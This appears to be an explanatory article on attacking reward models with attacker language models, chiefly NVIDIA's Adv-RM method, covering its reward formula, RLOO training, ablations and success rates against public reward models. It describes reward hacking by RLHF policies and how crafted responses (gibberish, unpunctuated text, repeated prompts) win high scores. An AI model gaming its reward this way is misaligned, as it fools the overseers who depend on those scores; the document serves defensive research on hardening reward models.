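# Attacker language models that generate adversarial responses for reward model training

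## What does it mean for a language model to attack a reward model?

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to take a prompt and a response and output a score instead of text. The score is meant to predict how much a human reader would like the response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making a chatbot helpful, requires judging far more responses than people could read. So people judge a sample, developers train the reward model on their judgments, and its scores replace human judgments for the rest of training. Researchers call the language model that learns from the scores the policy.

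A reward model sometimes gives a poor response a high score. Because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, the policy tends to end up producing such responses. Attacking a reward model means looking for these responses in advance. A second language model, the attacker, writes responses that the reward model overrates, and developers add them to the reward model's training data, marked as bad, before a policy learns to produce them. The word "attack" doesn't imply malice here, since the reward model's own developers use the attacker to improve it.

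### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data contains a good deal of disagreement.

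To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each competitor has a hidden strength and the stronger one wins more often. Applied to responses, it gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, written $\theta$, to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

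$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. A pair in which the chosen response leads by two points adds 0.13 to the sum. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong dominate the training.

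The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Developers therefore set the zero point themselves. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted its reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset had an average score of zero. The loss also covers only the responses in $\mathcal{D}$, so it does not measure how well the reward model generalises to other responses.

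### What the policy maximises

The policy starts as a copy of a model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations, the starting policy. RLHF then adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ to maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

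Here $P$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the starting policy, produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to what the reward model was trained on.

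The objective has a known best solution, an ideal policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this solution to imitate reinforcement learning without running it. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reward model overrates a response by one point, the ideal policy produces that response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as it should, relative to correctly scored responses. A response underrated by one point becomes rarer by the same factor. Underrating good responses is also harmful, but attackers look for overrated responses because those can fill the policy's output with bad answers.

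### Why the errors lie where the policy goes

Researchers call a response out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data on which the reward model learned. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, offer a fairly concrete account of why scores go wrong there. A reward model has two parts. The body of the language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$, and a final layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to get the score. The embedding owes most of its quality to pretraining on an enormous body of text and generalises well. The weights depend on the preference pairs alone. Under an idealised assumption (an infinitely wide network), the gap between true and predicted reward is, with high probability, at most

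$$b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(x,y)} + \text{constant}$$

where the matrix $M$ summarises the embeddings of every response in the preference data and $b$ depends on that data and on the confidence level. If many training responses had embeddings like this one, the bound is tight. If the embedding points in a direction that the data barely covers, the bound is loose, and the score could be far off in either direction. Optimisation then selects the errors that point upwards.

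Preference data usually covers the kinds of responses the policy writes at the start of training. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, for example, used responses from supervised models, before any reinforcement learning. Training against the reward model then moves the policy away from those responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length still helps. Gao et al. had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

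Some scoring errors slow improvement without making responses worse. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case where the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the noise breaks these assumptions or something else goes wrong, and Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mostly to out-of-distribution responses. This can happen without the policy deliberately manipulating the reward model, which they treat as a separate category and did not think their models could do.

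Reward hacking is the general term for this behaviour, in which a policy raises its score without improving true quality, or while lowering it. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training against the score makes the responses worse.

### The gold reward, and a curve that turns down

Detecting over-optimisation requires measuring true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as chosen. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

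They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Under both, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

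where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero at $d = a/b$, the point where all the optimisation has bought nothing. The team settled on this form with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it a real prediction rather than a fit after the fact. Larger proxies had smaller $b$ and $b'$, and so a later and higher peak.

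Two findings from Gao and colleagues bear on whether to repair the reward model or restrain the policy. The KL penalty did not help much. It made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. More preference data helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons.

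Aouad and colleagues (2026) studied how much more data helps, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, though plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Both functions grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples rather than policy training, so the exact law may not carry over. The theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no information about which responses are good, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. An attacker collects adaptively by looking for pairs that the current reward model gets wrong, so the slow growth rate is a result about untargeted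 data, and targeted data might do better.

Later experiments use the term "gold reward" for any stand-in for true quality, whether a stronger reward model, a language model judge, or human raters. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want, for example when labellers pick a response that only appears to do what they asked.

### Two conditions, one of them expensive

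An adversarial response is one that the target reward model (the reward model under attack) scores highly although its true quality is low. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, whose scheme Adv-RM trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, state this for a pair of responses. An attack succeeds if it produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ such that

$$R_{\text{target}}(x,y_1) > R_{\text{target}}(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

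The inequality on the left is easy to check because the developers own the target and can run it on as many responses as they can generate.

The hard part of an attack is establishing that the response is low quality. The direct way is to ask people, but developers built the reward model because asking people about every response costs too much. A cheap and accurate judge of quality would solve this, but developers who had one would use it as the reward model and not need an attacker. Older attacks on text classifiers largely avoid the problem by making small changes to an existing labeled text, such as swapping words for synonyms. If the changes preserve the meaning, the original label is still correct. An attacker that writes a whole response from scratch has no original label to reuse.

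If the attacker finds a high-scoring response that is good but the developers mistake it for a bad one, it enters the training data as the rejected half of a pair, and the reward model learns to give good responses lower scores. Any method without human labels therefore needs another way to judge whether a response is bad. Adv-RM relies on a low score from a second reward model. Adversarial preference optimization, in which the policy being trained is itself the attacker, needs a different method.

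### Where the idea comes from

The pattern of two models improving through competition is most familiar from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for producing images and other data. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples. A discriminator $D$ receives a sample $u$ and estimates the probability that it is real data and not the generator's work. They play the game

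$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(u)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between the generator and the discriminator, with one or more discriminator updates for each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, training ends when the generated samples match the distribution of the real data and the discriminator can do no better than give every sample a probability of one half of being real.

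Two years later, Amodei and colleagues applied the idea to rewards in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that a learning system already has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, since it benefits from exploiting any flaw that yields reward, while the reward function is static and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that could search for situations that the learning system rated high in reward but a human would label low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, and added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. The proposal takes up one paragraph in a list of possible remedies, and they did not build it. Bukharin and colleagues cite it as a forerunner but object that relying on human annotators would be expensive and difficult.

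Attacking a reward model differs from training a generative adversarial network in how the training data can be labeled. A discriminator's labels are automatic, because the training program records which samples came from the generator. Labeling a reward model's data by source carries some risk, since a response from the attacker may be perfectly good. People also train a generative adversarial network mainly to obtain the generator, whereas they train an attacker to get a better reward model.

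The word "adversarial" also describes two related lines of work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a language model writes prompts meant to make a chatbot misbehave. A classifier for offensive content found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. That attack exposes faults in the chatbot's replies, whereas an attacker on a reward model leaves the prompt unchanged and writes responses that expose faults in the scores. AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses no attacking language model. Its adversary is a minimisation with an exact solution. From the range of final-layer reward model weights that the preference data leaves plausible, it finds those that make the policy's average reward worst compared with a set of acceptable reference responses. The method then trains the policy to do well under those weights, which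 makes the policy more cautious but does not correct the reward model.

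## How does Adv-RM train an attacker?

Adv-RM's attacker is an ordinary chat model trained with reinforcement learning to write responses that score high with the target reward model and low with a second reward model. A filter then keeps the clearest cases. Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology published the method in April 2025. Most of the method's behaviour follows from the formula for the attacker's reward, and small changes to the formula's constants determine whether the attack works.

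### Putting two reward models on one scale

The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, and some models spread their scores more widely than others, so the same raw score may mean different things from different models. Bukharin and colleagues normalise each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a model's scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, a raw score of 12 becomes 1. Below, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the normalised scores from the target reward model and the second reward model.

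The choice of second reward model depends on the experiment. In the synthetic setting, where a larger reward model supplies the gold reward, both the target and the second reward model are built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They are trained on the same preference pairs and differ only in the random seed that sets the order of the data. For attacks on public reward models, the team uses another reward model that has already been trained. Against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, the second reward model is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

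The attacker needs only the two scores, not the target's parameters or gradients, so in principle the method works on any reward model that developers can run on a response.

### From disagreement to a low second score

The first version of the objective rewards disagreement. For a group of reward models, Bukharin and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of their scores, and with two models this is proportional to $|R_1 - R_2|$. They rely on earlier findings that reward models disagree more about out-of-distribution responses. In the two-model case the attacker, written $\pi_{\text{adv}}$, should solve

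$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_{\text{adv}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,|R_1(x,y) - R_2(x,y)|\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts and $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to prompt $x$. (The paper states the constraint as an average over responses, without saying what level the average must reach. The reward that it goes on to define applies the constraint to each response separately.)

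Setting a separate threshold for each prompt makes sense because the reward model's loss only compares responses to the same prompt. The model can therefore score every answer to an easy question above every answer to a hard one, so a single threshold would be too low for the easy question and too high for the hard one.

The problem with this objective is that two scores can differ by the same amount anywhere on the scale. A response with $R_1 = 1$ and $R_2 = -2$ has a gap of 3, because the target rates it above average and the second reward model rates it well below. A response with $R_1 = 4$ and $R_2 = 1$ has the same gap, but both models rate it above average, and it may well be excellent. Bukharin and colleagues recognized the risk that the attacker could settle on responses that every reward model scores highly, with the models differing only on how highly.

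Their revised objective keeps the threshold and replaces the gap with

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight, typically greater than 1. Rewriting the expression shows what the weight does:

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = (R_1 - R_2) - (\lambda - 1)\,R_2$$

The first part is the gap between the scores, now signed, so that it is positive only when the target reward model gives the higher score. The second part is a penalty that grows with the second reward model's score and disappears when $\lambda = 1$. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12, and at 10 the penalty has nine times the weight of the gap. The paper still calls this quantity uncertainty, but at such weights it mostly measures how low the second reward model scores the response.

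### The attacker's reward, worked through

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so the threshold has to become part of the reward:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is a penalty for missing the threshold. Its stated purpose is to ensure that a response in the lower case always earns less than one in the upper case. The lower case still includes $R_1$, so among responses that miss the threshold, those that come closer to it earn more.

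The table applies the formula to five invented responses to one prompt, with a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 25.

| Target score $R_1$ | Second score $R_2$ | Above threshold? | Reward at $\lambda = 10$ | Reward at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | yes | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | −6 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 | yes | −17.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | yes | −27.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −3 | no | −25.5 | −25.5 |

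At $\lambda = 10$, the response with scores of 1 and −2, the only one that looks adversarial, earns a much higher reward than any other. At $\lambda = 1$, it ties with the response that both reward models rate above average, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one over the other.

The penalty does not always rank responses as Bukharin and colleagues intend. The response with scores of 2.5 and 3 clears the threshold but receives −27.5, which is lower than the −25.5 for the response that missed it. The intended order is guaranteed only if $C$ is at least $\lambda R_2$ for every response above the threshold. With a penalty of 25 and a weight of 10, this condition fails when $R_2$ exceeds 2.5. The limit is about 2.1 at a weight of 12 and about 3.1 at a weight of 8.

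This probably matters little for most prompts, because a response that the second reward model places three standard deviations above average is useless as an attack, and the attacker should avoid it anyway. The problem is harder for a prompt where the second reward model gives nearly every response a high score. Most responses above the threshold could then earn less than responses below it, and the attacker would learn to miss the threshold. A larger penalty would correct this, but it would also make the threshold count for more in training and the second score for less.

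The paper also contains what must be a sign error. The formula subtracts $C$, but the list of settings gives $C = -25$, so the formula as written adds 25. The response with scores of −0.5 and −3 would then earn 24.5, more than the 21 for a successful attack, and the attacker would do better by missing the threshold. Since this contradicts the constant's stated purpose, the experiments almost certainly subtracted 25.

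The code would settle the question. In the paper's second version, dated 11 April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues promise to release all code and data, but by July 2025 they had listed neither a later version nor a code link on the paper's public record. Bukharin's doctoral dissertation, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment* (2025), completed two weeks after the second version, presents the attack in its last chapter.

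### Training with RLOO

To maximise this reward, Bukharin and colleagues use REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a variant of the much older REINFORCE algorithm. REINFORCE treats a complete response as a single action. It samples a response, looks up the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ to make that response more or less likely, in proportion to the reward. On average this follows the gradient

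$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The update direction is right on average, but single samples are noisy. Suppose every response to a prompt earns a reward of about −20. Each update then makes the sampled response less likely, even if it was the best one, and the differences between responses become clear only after many samples.

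The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of what a typical response to the prompt earns, so that the update depends on whether a response did better or worse than expected. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[b\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\phi \sum_y \pi_\phi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\phi 1 = 0$$

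Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most familiar algorithm for RLHF, gets its estimate from a critic, an additional model that learns to predict reward during training. RLOO does without a critic and so needs less memory, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. It samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each. *Back to Basics* (2024), which Bukharin and colleagues cite for the algorithm, credits the estimator to work by Kool and colleagues from 2019 and writes it as

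$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_i\mid x)$$

A response's baseline satisfies the independence condition because it leaves out that response's own reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point and adds that the result is closely related to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another common algorithm for training language models.

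Adv-RM samples four responses per prompt. Suppose they are the responses from the table with rewards of 21, −17.5, −27.5 and −25.5 at $\lambda = 10$. For the response that earned 21, the other three average −23.5, so its advantage (the number in square brackets in the formula) is 44.5. The advantages of the others are about −6.8, −20.2 and −17.5. The update makes the adversarial response much more likely and the rest less likely. Because of the faulty ordering, it also pushes harder against the response with scores of 2.5 and 3 than against the one that missed the threshold.

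With $\lambda = 1$, the same four responses receive rewards of 3, 0.5, −0.5 and −25.5, and their advantages are 11.5, 8.2, 6.8 and −26.5. The update now raises the probability of all three responses that clear the threshold by broadly similar amounts, including the two that the second reward model rates at 2 and 3, so the attacker would learn very little beyond clearing the threshold.

Subtracting the baseline also cancels the penalty when all four responses miss the threshold, because each reward then contains the same −25. Only the differences in $R_1$ remain, so on these prompts the attacker trains like an ordinary policy, towards a higher target score, until some of its responses meet the threshold. Such prompts should be rare at the start, so the attacker gets a useful signal from the first updates. It begins as a copy of the starting policy, and the threshold is that policy's average,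 so if about half of its responses beat the average, all four miss on only about one prompt in 16.

When developers use RLOO for ordinary RLHF, they can build the KL penalty into the reward, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) does. The attacker's reward in Adv-RM has no such term, and the published settings include no coefficient for one. This fits the attacker's purpose of finding responses unlike those the starting policy writes. But nothing in the reward keeps the text readable, so a nonsense response can still earn a high reward if the target reward model scores it above average and the second reward model scores it low.

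Adv-RM uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker in every experiment, even against a target with 340 billion parameters. It trains the attacker with the Adam optimiser, a constant learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 64. A run takes about 12 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, as long as training an ordinary policy in the same setup. In the synthetic setting, the target's score rose during training while the second reward model's score fell, and the resulting responses had a low gold reward.

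### Filtering what the attacker wrote

Bukharin and colleagues collect responses from the whole of the attacker's training, not only from the finished attacker. Many early ones must be close to what the starting policy would write, and some later attempts fail. To select the successes, they keep a response only if

$$R_1(x,y) > T(x) \quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big) > 1.96$$

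Here $Z$ is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds its average among the starting policy's responses. In a normal distribution, 2.5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average, so roughly one ordinary response in 40 would meet the second condition by chance.

In terms of the two scores, this condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose that both sets of scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the starting policy's responses, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The weighted difference then has a standard deviation of

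$$\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 - 2\lambda\rho}$$

At $\lambda = 10$, the standard deviation of the combined score is between 9 (if the two models' scores have a correlation of 1) and about 10 (if the correlation is 0), which puts the cut-off between 17.6 and 19.7. The response with scores of 1 and −2 has a combined score of 21, so it passes. If its second score were −1.5, its combined score would be only 16 and it would fail. The filter keeps responses that the second reward model scores nearly two standard deviations below average, while the target model's score only has to be above average. Since the evidence against a response comes almost entirely from $R_2$, the filter's reliability depends on how accurate the second reward model's low scores are.

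At $\lambda = 1$ the filter would lose most of its value. The cut-off would be at most 2.8 for any correlation between 0 and 1, so the response with scores of 4 and 1 and the response with scores of 1 and −2 would both pass, each with a weighted difference of 3.

### What happens when a part is missing

Bukharin and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them in the synthetic setting. For preference data, they used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to relabel HelpSteer2-Preference, a public set of human comparisons. They also used this model's scores as the gold reward for judging attacks.

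The test defines success more strictly than the earlier comparison of two responses. When two responses are similar, the target and the gold reward can rank them differently by chance, which would count as a success without exposing a fault in the target. The stricter definition requires the target to score the adversarial response above its average for the starting policy's responses, and the gold reward to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average for them. The paper describes this cutoff as the bottom 5% of the starting policy's responses, though for a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

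| Version of the attack | Strict success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% | 2.27 |
| Without filtering | 73.27% | 3.94 |
| With equal weights on the two reward models | 16.41% | 3.13 |
| Without the threshold on the target's score | 0% | 0 |

The attacker succeeds fairly often even without the filter. RLOO raises the average reward, but individual samples still vary, and the filter removes those whose second score isn't low enough. It is slightly unclear what the team switched off in this row, because the team also selects responses when it evaluates attacks. The attacker writes four responses per prompt, and only the one with the largest weighted difference counts. Removing that selection would also lower the success rate, because weaker attempts would count.

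The worked example shows why the rate falls so far with equal weights ($\lambda = 1$). Adding a point to the target's score increases the attacker's reward as much as taking a point off the second reward model's score, so the reward doesn't particularly favor bad responses. The two reward models in this experiment learned from identical data, and responses that raise one score will often raise the other. If the attacker shifts towards responses with two high scores and a moderate gap, it will seldom produce the worst responses by the gold reward.

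Without the threshold, the attacker can earn reward most easily by writing terrible responses. At $\lambda = 10$, the response with scores of −0.5 and −3, which the full method penalises, would earn 29.5 and beat the successful attack's 21. A response with scores of −2 and −5 would earn 48. The attacker would learn to drive down the second score even if the target's score also fell, and the target would be correct to score every one of its responses low. The strict definition also requires an above-average target score, which is what the threshold enforces, so a rate at or near zero is unsurprising.

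The paper does not say whether each row removes one part from the full method or adds to the removals above it. If the removals are separate, equal weights lower the success rate by about 77 percentage points. If they accumulate, equal weights lower it by about 57, from 73.27% to 16.41%. The 0% success rate without a threshold is easier to explain if the removals are separate, because the attacker would then keep the heavy weight on the second score, which pulls it towards terrible responses. With equal weights and no threshold, scores of −2 and −5 would earn a reward of 3, the same as scores of 1 and −2, so one might expect an occasional success.

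The standard errors reflect only the number of prompts. With 128 prompts, a success rate of 92.91% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9291 \times 0.0709/128}$, or 2.27 percentage points, the figure Bukharin and colleagues report. It therefore doesn't include how much the rate would vary if they retrained the attacker from a different seed. The drops for the weight and the threshold are so large that this variation hardly matters, but the filter's contribution of about 20 points is less certain.

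## How often do the attacks succeed, and what do the responses look like?

In the synthetic setting, Adv-RM's attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Against three public reward models, human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of its attacks. The adversarial responses are often crude. Some repeat the prompt instead of answering it, some have no punctuation, and some contain gibberish.

### Two definitions of success

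Bukharin and colleagues report results under two criteria for a successful attack. The standard criterion is met when the target reward model and the gold reward rank two responses in opposite orders. The strict criterion, also used in the ablation, is met when the target scores the response above average while the gold reward scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

The strict criterion needs a gold reward that gives scores. Human annotators and language model judges only compared pairs, so the results for public reward models all use the standard criterion.

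### The synthetic test

The gold reward is the same as in the ablation. Again, only the response with the largest weighted difference, out of four per prompt, counts as Adv-RM's attack. This selection does not use the gold reward, so it gives the attacker no unfair advantage. However, the success rate is for a response selected from four attempts, and a single attempt would probably succeed less often.

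| Attack | Standard success rate | Strict success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Over-optimised policy | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| StyleAdv (change of style) | 0% | 0% |
| Response to a different prompt | 0% | 0% |

The attacker's rates were slightly lower on prompts it had trained on (99.31% and 92.91%). The second rate matches the full method's figure in the ablation, so the ablation presumably used those prompts. The paper doesn't explain why the attacker did better on new prompts, but the result gives no sign that it had memorised answers to particular prompts.

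TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and the team kept the replacements that raised the target's score most. Preserving meaning helps in attacks on text classifiers but is a handicap here, because a response that keeps its meaning usually keeps most of its quality. Some of the edited responses scored slightly below the originals on the gold reward, but none fell far enough to meet the strict criterion. StyleAdv, which uses a language model to rewrite responses in styles such as Shakespearean English and biblical prose, has the same weakness. None of its rewrites succeeded even under the standard criterion.

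The last attack in the table reuses a response written for another prompt. Such a response is almost certainly bad, so the 0% success rate implies that the target rated these responses as bad.

Bukharin and colleagues trained the over-optimised policy by running ordinary RLHF against the target for 150 steps, three times as many as gave the best results. They found less reward hacking than one might expect, as the policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

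Adv-RM's perfect score needs careful interpretation because the gold model labelled the preference pairs used to train the second reward model. The second reward model therefore approximates the gold model, and a response that scores very low with one will tend to score low with the other. People may not rate the same response low. The synthetic test shows that the attacker can optimise its intended objective, but a test with human judges is needed to show that people would agree with the result.

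### Three public reward models and three kinds of judge

For that test, the team attacked Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and a third public model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. All three were among the top performers on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Four human annotators and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged the attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each judge confirmed.

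| Target and attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork 27B:** Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| TextFooler | 19.61% | 56% | 2% |
| Over-optimised policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| **Llama-Nemotron 70B:** Adv-RM | 83.01% | 71% | 24% |
| TextFooler | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Over-optimised policy | 23.64% | 7% | 3% |
| **Nemotron 340B:** Adv-RM | 78.85% | 76% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 17.86% | 38% | 2% |
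| Over-optimised policy | 17.65% | 23% | 19% |

The paper's introduction claims success rates of over 80% against these reward models, but no single judge's figures exceed 80% for all three. The human figure for Nemotron 340B is just under 80%, DeepSeek-R1's figure exceeds 80% only for Skywork, and Llama 405B's figure for Llama-Nemotron is 24%. The claim holds if one takes the highest figure for each target. It also holds for the average over the three targets with human judges (87%) or DeepSeek-R1 (82%), but not with Llama 405B (68%).

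People and Llama 405B disagreed most about the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, of which people confirmed 83% and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language model judges underestimate the success rate because adversarial responses may fool them too. That would make sense if related models share weaknesses, since this target and this judge are both Llama models. Llama 405B confirmed at least 82% of the attacks on the other two targets, neither of which is built on a Llama model. But DeepSeek-R1 isn't a Llama model, and its confirmation rate was also lowest for Llama-Nemotron 70B, so a shared family can't be the whole explanation.

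The results may also depend on how the judges' verdicts were counted. Each language model judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and a response counted as better only if the judge preferred it both times. If the verdict changed with the order, the attack counted as a failure. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, so the 24% figure could mean that Llama 405B usually preferred the adversarial response, or that its verdict often changed with the order.

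Language model judges can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed many more TextFooler attacks than people did on every target. On Skywork, it confirmed 56%, while people confirmed 20% and Llama 405B confirmed 2%. DeepSeek-R1 apparently penalises awkward synonyms heavily, and Llama 405B hardly at all. For subtle attacks, a success rate measured with a single language model judge could therefore be far too high or far too low.

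### What about 50 human judgments per method?

The human results deserve the most weight, but they come from a small sample. The four annotators did not know which method had produced a response, and they could mark two responses as similar in quality. The paper says they judged 50 samples for each method, but that can't be exact, because no whole number out of 50 gives 83.01% or 78.85%. The closest matches are 44 out of 53 and 41 out of 52, so the sample size probably varied a little. Bukharin and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

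With those counts, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 91% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and about 66% to 88% for Nemotron 340B. Both intervals include 80%, so either true rate could be above or below it. Even so, this attack clearly works better than the baselines, none of which exceeded 24% with human judges.

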